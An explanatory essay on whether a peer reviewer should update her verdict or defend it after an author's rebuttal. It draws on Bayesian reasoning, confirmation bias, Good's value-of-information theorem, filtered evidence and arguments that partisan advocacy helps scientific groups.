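# Should a reviewer update or defend a position? Truth-seeking and advocacy in argument

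## Updating, defending and reviewing

Journals, conferences and funding bodies ask specialists to assess research before they publish or fund it. In the broad sense, a reviewer is anyone who does this kind of assessment and whose verdict other people rely on, such as a journal referee, the editor above the referee, or a critic whom an author has invited to find flaws in an argument. Most reviewers form a view early, and then somebody argues against it. Philosophers, psychologists and the people who run peer review disagree about what the reviewer should do next. Some want the reviewer to revise the view in light of the argument, while others see good reasons to defend it.

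Suppose a journal sends a referee a paper reporting that test scores rose in primary schools that adopted a reading programme. The referee thinks the paper is unsound because the schools volunteered, and schools keen enough to volunteer may have been improving anyway. She recommends rejection. The author then sends a rebuttal, a written reply that the referee and editor read before the final decision. It shows that in the three years before the programme began, scores at the volunteer schools and the other schools followed the same trend.

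The referee can raise several objections to the reply. Three years is a short period, the test changed format in the second year, and the author may have tried several comparison groups and sent the one that looked best. If the referee wants to keep her verdict, she will find a reason to, because every analysis has faults. If she instead asks how far the reply should change her mind, the same objections will come up, but she will weigh each one and count it as a reason to change her mind less.

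### How far the reply should move her

A degree of belief is how confident a person is that a claim is true, as a number between 0 and 1. Let the claim be that the programme raised the scores, and let the referee's degree of belief on first reading be 0.2. As odds, that is 1 to 4: she thinks it four times as likely that the programme did nothing. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the effect of new evidence:

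$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

Here H is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Nickerson (1998) points out in *Confirmation Bias*, a survey of the psychology, that we learn little from an observation unless one of those two probabilities is much larger than the other.

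Suppose an author could produce reassuring records like these six times in ten if his programme worked and two times in ten if it did nothing. The second figure is well above zero because an author who wants a particular conclusion can search for a flattering comparison, so what he sends is filtered evidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The odds that the programme worked rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the degree of belief from 0.2 to 3/7, or about 0.43.

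So the referee has more than doubled her confidence in the claim, but she still thinks it more likely false than true. Updating means changing a degree of belief, up or down, by as much as the evidence warrants. A different reply could have lowered her confidence. Suppose the author had argued at length that nobody needs the earlier scores, a reply she would expect from one in ten honest authors and four in ten of those with nothing to show. The ratio would have been 1/4, and her degree of belief would have dropped to about 0.06. A courteous letter that corrects the typing errors is about equally likely either way, so it should not change her degree of belief.

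The figures above are invented, and nobody has such exact ones to hand, but the arithmetic still helps expose mistakes. One is to look at only half of the ratio. "An author with a bad paper would send exactly this" may be true, but the referee also needs to ask how often an author with a good paper would send it. Nickerson cites several experiments in which people make this kind of mistake, attending to how well the evidence fits the hypothesis they have in mind and ignoring how well it fits the alternative. Another mistake is to treat every small change in belief as no change. A second, independent piece of evidence as good as the first would take the referee to odds of 9 to 4, a degree of belief of 0.69, and she would then side with the author. If she instead considers each piece separately, sees that it does not overturn her verdict, and goes back to 0.2, she will never change her verdict,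 however many pieces arrive.

So an observer cannot tell from the outcome alone whether a reviewer has updated. If the paper had been about telepathy and the referee had started at 0.01, the same likelihood ratio of 3 would have taken her only to about 0.03. She would seem not to have changed her mind, even though she had updated correctly. An example from the blog Astral Codex Ten shows the effect of the prior. We would easily believe a friend who reported a coyote in the California hills, but not one who reported a polar bear.

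The size of a change in belief also doesn't match how much it feels like a defeat. On the same blog, in a review of Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset* (2021), the writer remarks that going from 90% to 70% is no more embarrassing than going from 60% to 40%. The first move is larger in odds, since it takes evidence of nearly 4 to 1 against the belief, while the second takes a little over 2 to 1. But only the second crosses 50%, so other people will describe that one as backing down.

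Reviewers have to turn a degree of belief into a verdict, and some conferences now ask them to explain how they did so. The machine-learning conference ICLR, in its 2026 guide, asks reviewers to keep "a spirit of openness to changing your initial recommendation", in either direction, and to state at the end what did or did not change it. In one of the guide's model reviews, the reviewer says in advance which clarifications would raise the score. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, asks reviewers whose evaluation has changed to revise the review and explain the change. The robotics conference CoRL, in its *Instruction for Reviewers*, requires a statement of whether the rebuttal changed the reviewer's view. Because a low enough first score can lead to a paper's rejection before its authors can reply, CoRL also asks reviewers to consider beforehand whether a rebuttal could answer the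 problem. None of the three conferences requires reviewers to change their recommendation, so a reviewer who stays at "reject" and explains why has complied.

### Advocacy, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias

Advocacy is arguing for a conclusion fixed in advance, choosing reasons because they support it. Nickerson's examples are attorneys and debaters, who may raise a counterargument, but only to show what is wrong with it. Advocates usually argue in front of other people, and they may or may not believe the conclusion themselves.

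Motivated reasoning also happens in private. The term now usually means reasoning shaped by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, which Kunda (1990) calls a directional goal. The standard account, set out in her paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, also covers reasoning with an accuracy goal, the wish to find the right answer whatever it is. Somebody with a directional goal tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and so searches memory for facts and rules that would support the desired conclusion. This search is biased, but the reasoner does not notice that a different wish would have turned up different facts, so the result feels like an objective assessment. Kunda writes that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", so a reasoner who finds too little support accepts the unwelcome conclusion.

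This means the referee can end up defending her position without being dishonest. She would sincerely notice that three years is short, but she would not notice that she had never thought so about papers she liked.

Kunda also reviews experiments that make people want to be accurate, for instance by warning them that they will have to justify their judgment to others. In simulated murder trials, the warning made people rely less on what they had heard first, but only when it came before the evidence. People warned after reading the evidence, but before judging, did no better than people who got no warning. The wish to be accurate can also backfire. In another experiment, people who expected to justify themselves were more likely to soften a prediction when they received irrelevant information. A conscientious referee makes the same mistake by raising a score half a point because the author's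 letter was courteous.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, trust and remember what fits one's present belief, whatever the motive. It starts from an existing belief, whereas motivated reasoning starts from a wish. In the best-known demonstration, which Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants have no reason to want any particular answer. The experimenter gives them the triplet 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind it. They typically guess "successive even numbers" and test the guess by proposing more successive even numbers. If the rule is really "any three numbers in ascending order", they hear "yes" every time and never discover their mistake, because they never propose a triplet that their own guess forbids.

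The two can even pull against each other. Suppose the author of the reading paper is an old friend of the referee. She believes the paper unsound and hopes that it is sound. Confirmation bias would then have her undervalue the rebuttal, and motivated reasoning would have her overvalue it. More often they pull the same way, above all once she has filed her report, because now she has a belief and also a wish to have been right. Nickerson reads the experimental record as showing that people who have taken a position go on mainly to defend it, even if they had weighed the evidence fairly up to then. (How far trained experts do this in their own fields is a separate question, with evidence of its own.)

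### The party, the reviewer and the inquirer

Much of the disagreement about updating and defending comes from confusing three roles. The reading paper's author is a party, who argues a case and isn't blamed for putting it well. The referee judges that case. A researcher alone, wondering whether to believe her own results, is an inquirer, who has to produce the arguments on every side and then judge them. Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, distinguish the first two roles by comparing a lawyer, who selects arguments to build a case, with a judge, who weighs them to find out what is true.

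In the adversarial courts of England and the United States, lawyers for each side present the evidence and the judge mostly listens. In the inquisitorial courts of much of the rest of the world, the judge leads the fact-finding and then decides, which is close to the inquirer's job.

Peer review fits neither pattern well, and this is the main source of the referee's trouble. She starts out as a judge, but to judge she has to raise objections, and an objection such as "the schools were already improving" is a claim of her own. When the author replies, he attacks that claim. Unlike a courtroom judge, she then has a stake in the dispute and still gives the editor a verdict on it.

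One person can also deliberately play each part in turn. In Cicero's *De Oratore*, a dialogue on the art of speaking, the advocate Antonius describes how he prepares a case. He meets the client alone and argues the opponent's side, so that the client will state his own case as boldly as he can. After the client leaves, Antonius goes through the case as himself, as the adversary and as the judge. He keeps the points that would help more than they hurt and discards the rest. The speech is pure advocacy, but the assessment behind it has to be accurate, because an advocate who misjudges how a point will strike the judge will hurt his own case. Antonius, at least as Cicero presents him, can defend a position in public without any motivated reasoning in private. It is much less certain that ordinary people can separate the two.

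### Socrates, the orators and the scout

The ideal of welcoming refutation is usually traced to Plato's *Gorgias*, quoted here in W. R. M. Lamb's translation. Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, claims that an orator can speak against anybody on any question and win over the crowd. He adds that he has often persuaded sick people to accept a treatment when their own doctor could not. Socrates notices an inconsistency, but before pointing it out he observes that people in a dispute tend to take any correction as jealousy and argue "in a spirit of contention rather than of inquiry". He first wants to know what sort of person Gorgias is. Socrates says he is "just as glad, mind you, to be refuted as to refute", and he considers being refuted the greater benefit. He thinks nothing is as bad for a person as a false opinion on the matters they are discussing, so the loser of the argument is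 freed from a great evil, while the winner has only done this for someone else.

Gorgias's pupil Polus doesn't believe Socrates. When Gorgias contradicts himself, Polus complains that Socrates is fond of this result and led Gorgias into it with his questions.

The orators had their own long tradition in this quarrel. Gorgias compares rhetoric to boxing, whose teachers pass on the skill for proper use and cannot be blamed when a pupil hits his father. Antonius's advice to prepare the other side's case as thoroughly as one's own belongs to the same tradition.

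Galef, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, gave the contrast its current popular names. In MBS.works' *Julia Galef Transcript* (2021), she explains that a person in "soldier mindset" reasons, often unconsciously, like a soldier defending beliefs against attack, while a person in "scout mindset" tries to get the map right. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, a review of her book, describes the scout as welcoming contrary information because it corrects the map. In an interview on Zencastr, Galef says that the official term for soldier mindset is directionally motivated reasoning, which ties it to Kunda's work. She also offers a quick way to recognise it. We ask "can I accept this?" of things we want to believe, and "must I believe this?" of things we don't. The referee who starts listing faults in the three years of scores is asking the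 second question. Galef's check, in effect, is for the referee to imagine that the same records had supported her objection, and to ask whether three years would still seem short.

A scout works for an army and may badly want the enemy to be weak, but has to report it when the enemy is strong. Galef is therefore criticizing something narrower than advocacy. Antonius in his study is a good scout, though he is not neutral. Galef also grants that soldier mindset has its uses, but argues that people rely on it too heavily. Kling suspects that this mindset survives because groups gain from loyalty even where each member would do better to doubt.

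### Four positions

Those who favour updating say that the referee should change her degree of belief as far as the rebuttal warrants and base her verdict on the result, partly because evidence that takes no time or money to gather cannot, on average, make a rational person's decisions worse. Those who favour partisan advocates say that a group finds the truth more reliably when its members argue opposing cases as hard as they can, so a referee who fights for her objection may be helping the group. Others hold that it is often rational to keep a view despite an argument one cannot yet answer. Some philosophers separate defending a position from believing it. On their account, the referee may endorse her objection, committing herself to defend and develop it, while adjusting her degree of belief in it to fit the evidence.

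## The case for updating

The best argument for updating comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In a simplified case, a referee must either accept or reject a paper. Accepting a sound paper is worth +1, accepting an unsound one is worth −1, and rejecting is worth 0 either way. She believes the paper is sound with probability 0.6. Before deciding, she can run a check, such as repeating the author's analysis on the data he supplied. A sound paper passes the check with probability 0.9. An unsound paper passes with probability 0.3, because some faults survive a faithful repetition. For now, we assume the check takes no time or effort.

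### What a free check is worth

Out of a hundred such papers, 60 are sound and 40 are unsound. Without the check, the referee's better option is to accept them all, which earns 60 − 40 = 20 points, or 0.20 a paper. With the check, 54 of the sound papers and 12 of the unsound ones pass. She accepts those 66 and rejects the other 34, of which 6 are sound and 28 are unsound. This earns 54 − 12 = 42 points, or 0.42 a paper.

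A colleague of hers runs the same check, so he has all the information she has, but he ignores it and accepts every paper. He earns 42 points on the papers that pass and loses 22 on the papers that fail, which puts him back at 0.20.

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. Anyone who maximises expected value (the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability) and updates by Bayes' rule can expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before choosing as by choosing straight away. Someone who looks can still do whatever she would have done without looking, and she can also choose a different action for each result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with tax policy. A government that wants the highest national income could impose the one tax system that works best for the country as a whole. If it instead gave each state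 the system that works best there, no state would earn less, so the national total could not be lower.

In symbols, let *a* stand for an action, let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results, and let V(*a* | Eₖ) be the expected value of the action once the result is Eₖ. Then:

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a V(a \mid E_k) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\,V(a \mid E_k)$$

On the left, the referee sees the result and picks the best action for it. On the right, she picks one action for all results, as she must if she decides without seeing the result. With her numbers, the left side is 0.66 × 0.636 + 0.34 × 0 = 0.42 and the right side is 0.20.

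The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the result. A much weaker check might pass sound papers with probability 0.6 and unsound ones with probability 0.5. Of every 100 papers, 44 would fail it, 24 of them sound and 20 unsound, so a referee would be right to keep her verdict and accept a paper that fails. Her degree of belief that the paper is sound should still change, from 0.6 to 0.55 after a failure or 0.64 after a pass.

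Evidence that leaves the verdict unchanged can still improve the expected accuracy of the referee's belief. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) presents a companion theorem by the philosopher Graham Oddie that concerns accuracy alone. Gathering evidence never lowers the accuracy a rational person expects her degrees of belief to have, and very often raises it. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared gap between the degree of belief and the truth (1 if the paper is sound, 0 if not). When the referee's degree of belief is 0.6, her expected inaccuracy is 0.24. The good check lowers it to about 0.15, and the feeble one only to 0.238.

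Good wrote his note in response to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had published ten years earlier. Ayer was attacking the theory that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that theory, a horse's probability of winning given only the name of its jockey is just as correct as its probability given everything relevant to the race. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the better-informed probability. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that others had already found essentially Good's answer. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey left a proof in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

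One objection to Good's solution matters a good deal for reviewers. His theorem covers the decision to gather new evidence, whereas Ayer had asked why we should use evidence we already have. Good answered that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and that the same proof applies if doing so takes almost no effort. Astral Codex Ten's review of Galef's book describes a scientist, Bethany Brookshire, who complained online that men wrote to her as "Ms." while women wrote "Dr." The post spread widely, so she went back through hundreds of old emails, found that men had used "Dr." more often than women had, and published a correction. She already had the evidence in her inbox, just as a referee already has the rebuttal when deciding whether to take it into account.

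The proof also assumes that looking at the evidence does not change what the actions are worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who could find out who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She is right to refuse the information, because it would spoil the novel. Refereeing is mostly free of this problem, because opening the author's letter does not change whether the reading programme worked.

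### Nobody can plan to be confirmed

Before she runs the check, the referee already knows where she might end up. A pass will take her from 0.6 to 0.818, and a failure will take her down to 0.176. She expects to pass the paper with probability 0.66 and to fail it with probability 0.34, and 0.66 × 0.818 + 0.34 × 0.176 = 0.6. The average of her possible future degrees of belief is exactly the one she has now. This holds for any claim H and any evidence E:

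$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not-}E)\,P(\text{not-}E)$$

The rule is called conservation of expected evidence. If one result would raise her confidence, the opposite result must lower it, and the more likely the first result is, the larger the drop must be relative to the rise. Here a pass is about twice as likely as a failure, so it changes her confidence about half as much.

People can treat opposite observations as evidence for the same conclusion without noticing. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches, described in 1631 how their judges reasoned. A wicked life was proof of guilt, and so was a virtuous one, since witches take care to seem virtuous. Fear in prison counted against the accused, and so did calm. Reviewers have milder versions of this habit. A reviewer who calls a short proof trivial and a long proof obscure has stopped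 responding to the paper. So has one who treats a rebuttal that concedes a fault as an admission of guilt and one that concedes nothing as evasion.

The philosopher Bernhard Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that nobody can knowingly get around the rule by choosing where to look. He imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him. He could talk only to the people likely to think well of him, but since he knows he picked them, their praise is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, and anything lukewarm is worse news than usual. Asking a loyal friend to speak up only if the news is good doesn't help either, because silence then becomes bad news.

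In one of Salow's examples, a person who wants to believe that a coin favours heads decides to keep tossing it until heads are ahead of tails. If she already knows the coin doesn't favour tails, she is certain to succeed. Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads two times in three. If the first toss is heads, she stops with evidence for the bias, at a likelihood ratio of 4/3. If it takes her seven tosses, she stops with four heads and three tails, which is slightly more probable with a fair coin. So she can guarantee that heads will be ahead, but not that she will have evidence of bias. A referee who keeps requesting analyses until one goes against the paper is doing much the same thing. That failure should count for less with each earlier analysis that supported the paper.

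Salow's claim is about evidence, and he grants that beliefs are easier to manipulate. If he printed the case for a claim in a handsome typeface and the case against it in Comic Sans, he would probably end up believing the claim. He also thinks it plausible that people generally give too little weight to how the facts they see were selected. Motivated reasoning, as Kunda describes it, depends on this neglect, because a reasoner who noticed how she had searched would have to discount what she found.

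### Verdicts that were never in doubt

The colleague who accepts every paper also does the editor a disservice. His verdict is the same whether a paper is sound or unsound, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. An editor who thinks a paper has a 0.6 probability of being sound should stay at 0.6 after he recommends acceptance. The editor should move to 0.82 if the referee who follows her check recommends acceptance, and to 0.18 if she recommends rejection.

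Editors usually don't know which kind of referee they have. If half are careful and half are stubborn, an acceptance should raise the editor's confidence only to 0.69, because it may have come from a stubborn referee, who accepts everything. The stubborn referees make the careful ones' acceptances less useful. Rejections in this example are as informative as they would be if every referee were careful, since the stubborn ones never reject a paper.

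In Eliezer Yudkowsky's fable *The Bottom Line*, an auctioneer is selling two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. There are imperfect signs of which one it is, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more. The owner of box B wins the bidding, so the arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with signs that favour B. A curious inquirer first lists all the signs for both boxes, works out the probabilities, and only then writes at the bottom that B has the diamond with probability 85%. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's conclusion but not the arguer's, which depended only on who bid more. The signs the arguer listed afterwards could not make that conclusion more reliable.

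Yudkowsky intends this mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. If your brakes squeal and you don't want to pay for a repair, you can collect reasons why the car is fine, but your decision really comes from a policy of never making expensive repairs.

A committed referee's report can still be useful, because its reasons may carry information even though its verdict does not. If the referee points out that the schools in the reading study volunteered, the editor can check that regardless of the referee's motives. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that a convincing case for a false claim is usually hard to build, so a convincing case is some evidence for the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on the listener, and someone whom skilful people can easily talk into falsehoods should update very little.

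### Evidence chosen by somebody else

The referee's evidence on the reading programme is filtered, because the author chose which records to send. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a simple model of her problem. A coin has either a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Somebody tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

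Yudkowsky answers that the probability could be almost anything, and simple calculations support this. If the speaker chose those three tosses before seeing any results, three heads out of three is strong evidence, and the probability is 0.89. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability is only 0.06. If the speaker wants to persuade us that the coin favours heads, and reports three heads whenever there are at least three, the probability is 0.59. The report is true in all three cases, but its likelihood ratio depends on how the speaker chose what to mention.

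The same essay applies this to the television game in which a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another to show an empty room and offers a switch. If the host always does this, the contestant should switch. If he does it only when the contestant has picked the prize, switching always loses.

When an advocate gives reasons one at a time, the listener's belief should follow an odd path. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky describes a listener who begins at 0.5 and grows steadily more confident as the arguer makes points in favour of box B. When the arguer stops, her confidence drops sharply, because she now knows there are no more points to come. Salow's jury works in a similar way. At the end of the prosecution's case the jurors should still have an open mind, even if the case was fairly strong, because they knew all along that the prosecutor would present only incriminating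 facts. They should move only if the case is stronger or weaker than they would expect a prosecutor to be able to make. (The court's own remedy is to hear a second advocate with the opposite motive.)

A referee can easily turn this into an excuse to dismiss any rebuttal on the ground that the author would say that. Yudkowsky's essay closes with a warning against this, because somebody who already knows a dispute well usually knows the best arguments on her own side. If an opponent leaves those arguments out, he hides nothing from her, and the omission gives her no reason to suppose that further unseen facts support her. The referee wrote the objections, so she knows the case against the paper. She should give full weight to any step in the author's reasoning that she can check, but be cautious about comparisons he may have tried and not sent, since she can't see those.

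### Tenacity and its opposite

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce criticizes people who refuse to update in "The Fixation of Belief" (1877). He describes doubt as an uncomfortable state and inquiry as the struggle to escape it. The simplest way out is what he calls the method of tenacity, in which you choose an answer you like, keep repeating it to yourself, and turn away from anything that might disturb it. Peirce recalls that somebody once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade.

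Peirce grants that a tenacious person can live contentedly, and he thinks it would be presumptuous to call such a person irrational. He objects that tenacity fails at its own purpose, which is to settle belief. Tenacious people live among others, and sooner or later they notice that those others have just as much right to their different opinions, so the doubt comes back. This seems even truer of a referee, whose job is to deal with somebody who disagrees with her. Peirce prefers the method of science because it lets something outside our opinions settle them. That is close to asking for evidence with a likelihood ratio other than 1, although Peirce's reason is that it makes belief stable, while I. J. Good's is that it leads to better decisions.

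In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that someone who knows only her own side of a question doesn't know even that side well, and that if she can't answer the opposing reasons, she has no ground for preferring either opinion. Mill takes Cicero's way of preparing a case as a model, but he thinks private study is not enough. He insists on hearing the arguments from people who believe them and will defend them in earnest, because a friendly teacher's summary leaves out their real force. On this view, a rebuttal offers a referee something she can't get by imagining what the author might say.

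Mill also admits that open discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme, because they reject a truth more violently when it comes from an opponent. The discussion benefits calmer, more disinterested bystanders. A referee ought to be one of those bystanders, but by the time the rebuttal arrives she has filed her own objections and may have become a partisan.

The referee needs some counterweight to confirmation bias, and Alsharif and Symons (2020), in *Open-mindedness as a Corrective Virtue*, propose open-mindedness. They take the idea of a corrective from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who held that courage is a virtue only because people tend to run away when they ought to stand firm. In the same way, they argue, open-mindedness is a disposition to resist confirmation bias, which affects which evidence people attend to, how charitably they interpret it, and whom they choose to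 associate with. Our referee could read only the weak paragraphs of the letter, take every ambiguity in the worst sense, or show it only to colleagues who already dislike this kind of study.

Alsharif and Symons's account helps with an objection that the philosopher Jeremy Fantl has explored. If you know that something is true, being open to arguments against it can only lose you knowledge. This would be a serious objection if being open-minded meant giving in to arguments. But if it means resisting a bias, the referee can be open-minded and still conclude that she was right. Alsharif and Symons accept that the bias sometimes has good results, since a dogmatic scientist may ignore contrary results for bad reasons and still, by luck, have backed the true hypothesis. They don't claim that people can make themselves more open-minded by trying, although they point to experiments in which some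 training against bias seemed to help.

### Time, and a reviewer who misjudges

The argument so far has assumed that the check is free. Ahmed and Salow stress that this means it takes no money or time and uses up no other opportunities, so Good's theorem doesn't require anyone to have every accountant in town look over a tax return. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of David Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* raises the same worry more generally. People have short lives and short attention spans, and even when they have gathered all the evidence, the amount can overwhelm them. Some ways of rationing the effort are better than others.

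In the referee's example, the first check was worth 0.22 a paper. If she runs a second, independent check, just as good, on the 66 papers that passed, about 49 of the 54 sound papers and 4 of the 12 unsound ones will pass again. If she accepts only the papers that pass twice, her total rises from 42 to 45, a gain of less than 0.05 for each paper she checks again. Running a second check on the failures is worth nothing, because even a paper that fails and then passes is more likely unsound than sound. If the effort of a check is equivalent to losing 0.1, she should run it once and stop. She can reasonably decline to read the author's third letter, but once she has read it, she can't use lack of time as a reason to ignore it.

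A more serious difficulty is that the referee may not update properly. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's argument assumes people are certain they will respond to evidence by Bayes' rule. Without that assumption, rationality can require someone to refuse free and relevant evidence. Suppose the referee mistakes the feeble check from earlier for the good one and rejects every paper that fails it. She accepts only the 56 papers that pass, of which 36 are sound and 20 are not, and earns 16 points, when she would have earned 20 without the check. This is arguably why many journals hide authors' names from referees. A name is free and often relevant evidence, since some researchers have better records than others, but few editors trust referees to give it only the weight it deserves.

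Wishful updating can do more damage. Suppose only 40 in 100 papers are sound. A referee who doesn't look at them should reject them all and score 0. If she runs ten independent checks of the good kind on each paper but remembers only the passes, nearly every unsound paper will pass at least one. She will then accept almost everything and lose about 18 points per hundred papers.

Even a perfect Bayesian may be in trouble if she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions numbered 0 to 59. A glance places the hand to within one step either side. Somebody offers her two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. Before she looks, each bet has an even chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. If the hand points to 53, a glance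 leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. She knows in advance that the same thing will happen at every position, so she should refuse to look. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can really work like this. Salow's paper on fishing for compliments argues that it can't, because people could then bias their own inquiries in ways that plainly don't work. A check that prints "pass" or "fail" doesn't have the problem, but a referee's sense of how convincing an argument feels might. Ahmed and Salow advise making your action depend on the answer to a question. For the referee, asking whether the two groups of schools had the same trend is better than asking herself how impressed she is.

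No real referee has figures like 0.9 and 0.3, but she can still act on the check. Since she starts at 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2 that the paper is sound, a failure should lead her to reject it whenever unsound papers fail more than one and a half times as often as sound ones. For the good check the true ratio is 7, so she could guess 2 or 20 and still make the right choice. For the feeble check it is 1.25, so a guess of 2 would lead her to reject a paper she should accept. The right choice also depends on her starting point. A referee who began at 0.9 would need a ratio above 9 before a failure should change her verdict, so she would be right to accept a paper that had just failed the good check.

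## The case for partisan advocates

The calculation behind the case for updating measured how well one referee did on her own verdicts. A research field also needs the group to reach the right answer, and a group can sometimes do that even when its members reason badly on their own. Some psychologists and philosophers of science think groups do better when their members defend their own sides. If they are right, a referee who fights for her objection may help the field more than one who calmly weighs the author's reply and gives way.

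### Reasoning as a tool for persuasion

Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) presents the best-known theory of this kind, arguing that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's attempts at persuasion.

The case for partisan advocates starts from a problem in communication. We learn a great deal from other people, but some of them would gain by misleading us, so we check how far we trust a speaker and whether the message fits what we already believe. A listener who rejected everything that failed those checks would be safe from liars but would also miss true news from strangers. A speaker can get round this by giving reasons. She starts from premises the listener already accepts and shows him that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent with them. He doesn't have to trust her, because he can check that step himself.

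Mercier and Sperber predict from this that people will show a strong confirmation bias when they produce arguments, because someone who wants to convince you has little use for the reasons on your side. They also predict that people will be much fairer when they evaluate other people's arguments, because a listener loses by accepting bad arguments and also by rejecting good ones. In the studies they review, people who had to state and defend an opinion rarely thought of objections to it. But when experimenters showed mock jurors a verdict different from their own, nearly all of them found arguments against that verdict.

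A later experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues found the same difference within one person. The philosopher Uwe Peters describes it in *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science*, a defence of bias in science. People gave arguments for their answers to some reasoning problems, then assessed arguments that supposedly came from other participants but included some of their own. About half didn't notice. Of those, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid.

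The most striking evidence comes from another of Peter Wason's puzzles. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Mercier and Sperber report that about 10% of people get this right alone, and that in one study 80% did when they worked in groups.

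Some groups must have solved the puzzle by combining partly right answers, which Mercier and Sperber say happens often. If one person in ten can solve it alone, a group of five has only a 41% chance of containing a solver (1 − 0.9⁵), so not every successful group can have had a member who knew the answer and told the rest. The transcripts also show that most participants gave up a wrong answer only after the others had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong.

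So these groups succeeded because people argued hard and because those who were wrong changed their minds. Mercier and Sperber's theory depends on both. The card puzzle also helps because people can recognise its answer once somebody explains it, whereas a dispute over whether three years of test scores are enough often has no such answer. Discussion can even do harm when everyone agrees at the start, because each member adds reasons for the shared view, nobody challenges them, and the group becomes more confident.

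In a published reply, *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, the psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument. He adds that people then came to use it for reflection and important decisions. If so, the origin of reasoning doesn't tell us how a reviewer should use it now.

### Keeping a theory alive

Philosophers of science had defended stubbornness long before this, for a different reason. Karl Popper is famous for arguing that scientists should try to refute their theories, but he also wrote that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress". He thought scientists could find out how much a theory explains only if somebody defended it tenaciously against its rivals.

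One reason for having partisan advocates is that any test of a theory also relies on assumptions about the instruments, the samples and much else, and one of those may be at fault when the result contradicts the theory. Someone who cares little about the theory will probably drop it, while someone committed to it will check the assumptions for a mistake and sometimes find one.

The history of stomach ulcers is the standard example. In the early 1950s some researchers thought that bacteria caused ulcers and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most of the field abandoned the bacterial hypothesis, although it was correct. Palmer had used a stain that barely shows the bacterium responsible, and the mistake became clear only in the 1980s.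 The philosopher Kevin Zollman, whose account Peters summarises, partly blames supporters of the bacterial hypothesis for giving it up too readily.

Peters points out that stubbornness mattered on both sides of this dispute. Supporters of the bacterial theory had too little, while supporters of the acid theory had plenty, which also held the field back. General advice to be stubborn would have encouraged both. Better updating might have helped too. If a stain can hardly show the bacterium, researchers are about as likely to see nothing whether or not it is there. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and Palmer's thousand biopsies should not have changed anyone's view much. But few researchers can have known in 1954 that the stain was so poor, and a stubborn one might have found out by trying another.

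The philosopher Miriam Solomon makes a similar argument from the dispute over continental drift. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, and most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the ocean floor persuaded them in the 1960s. Solomon argues that tendencies such as confirmation bias helped the theory survive and spread in the meantime. More generally, when several theories each explain something and none explains everything, a field should spread its effort among them. Scientists attached to different theories will do this without anybody organising it.

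Peters argues that grants and prizes would not spread researchers' effort across theories as well as partisanship does, because outside rewards tend to weaken people's own interest in a task, and someone who already believes in a theory will explore it more thoroughly than someone who is paid to. He imagines five scientists with four weeks to choose among five explanations of how life began. If all five study every explanation impartially, he expects each explanation to be treated shallowly and dropped at the first serious difficulty. If each scientist champions one explanation and attacks the other four, he expects the group to have a better-developed case for every explanation when it chooses.

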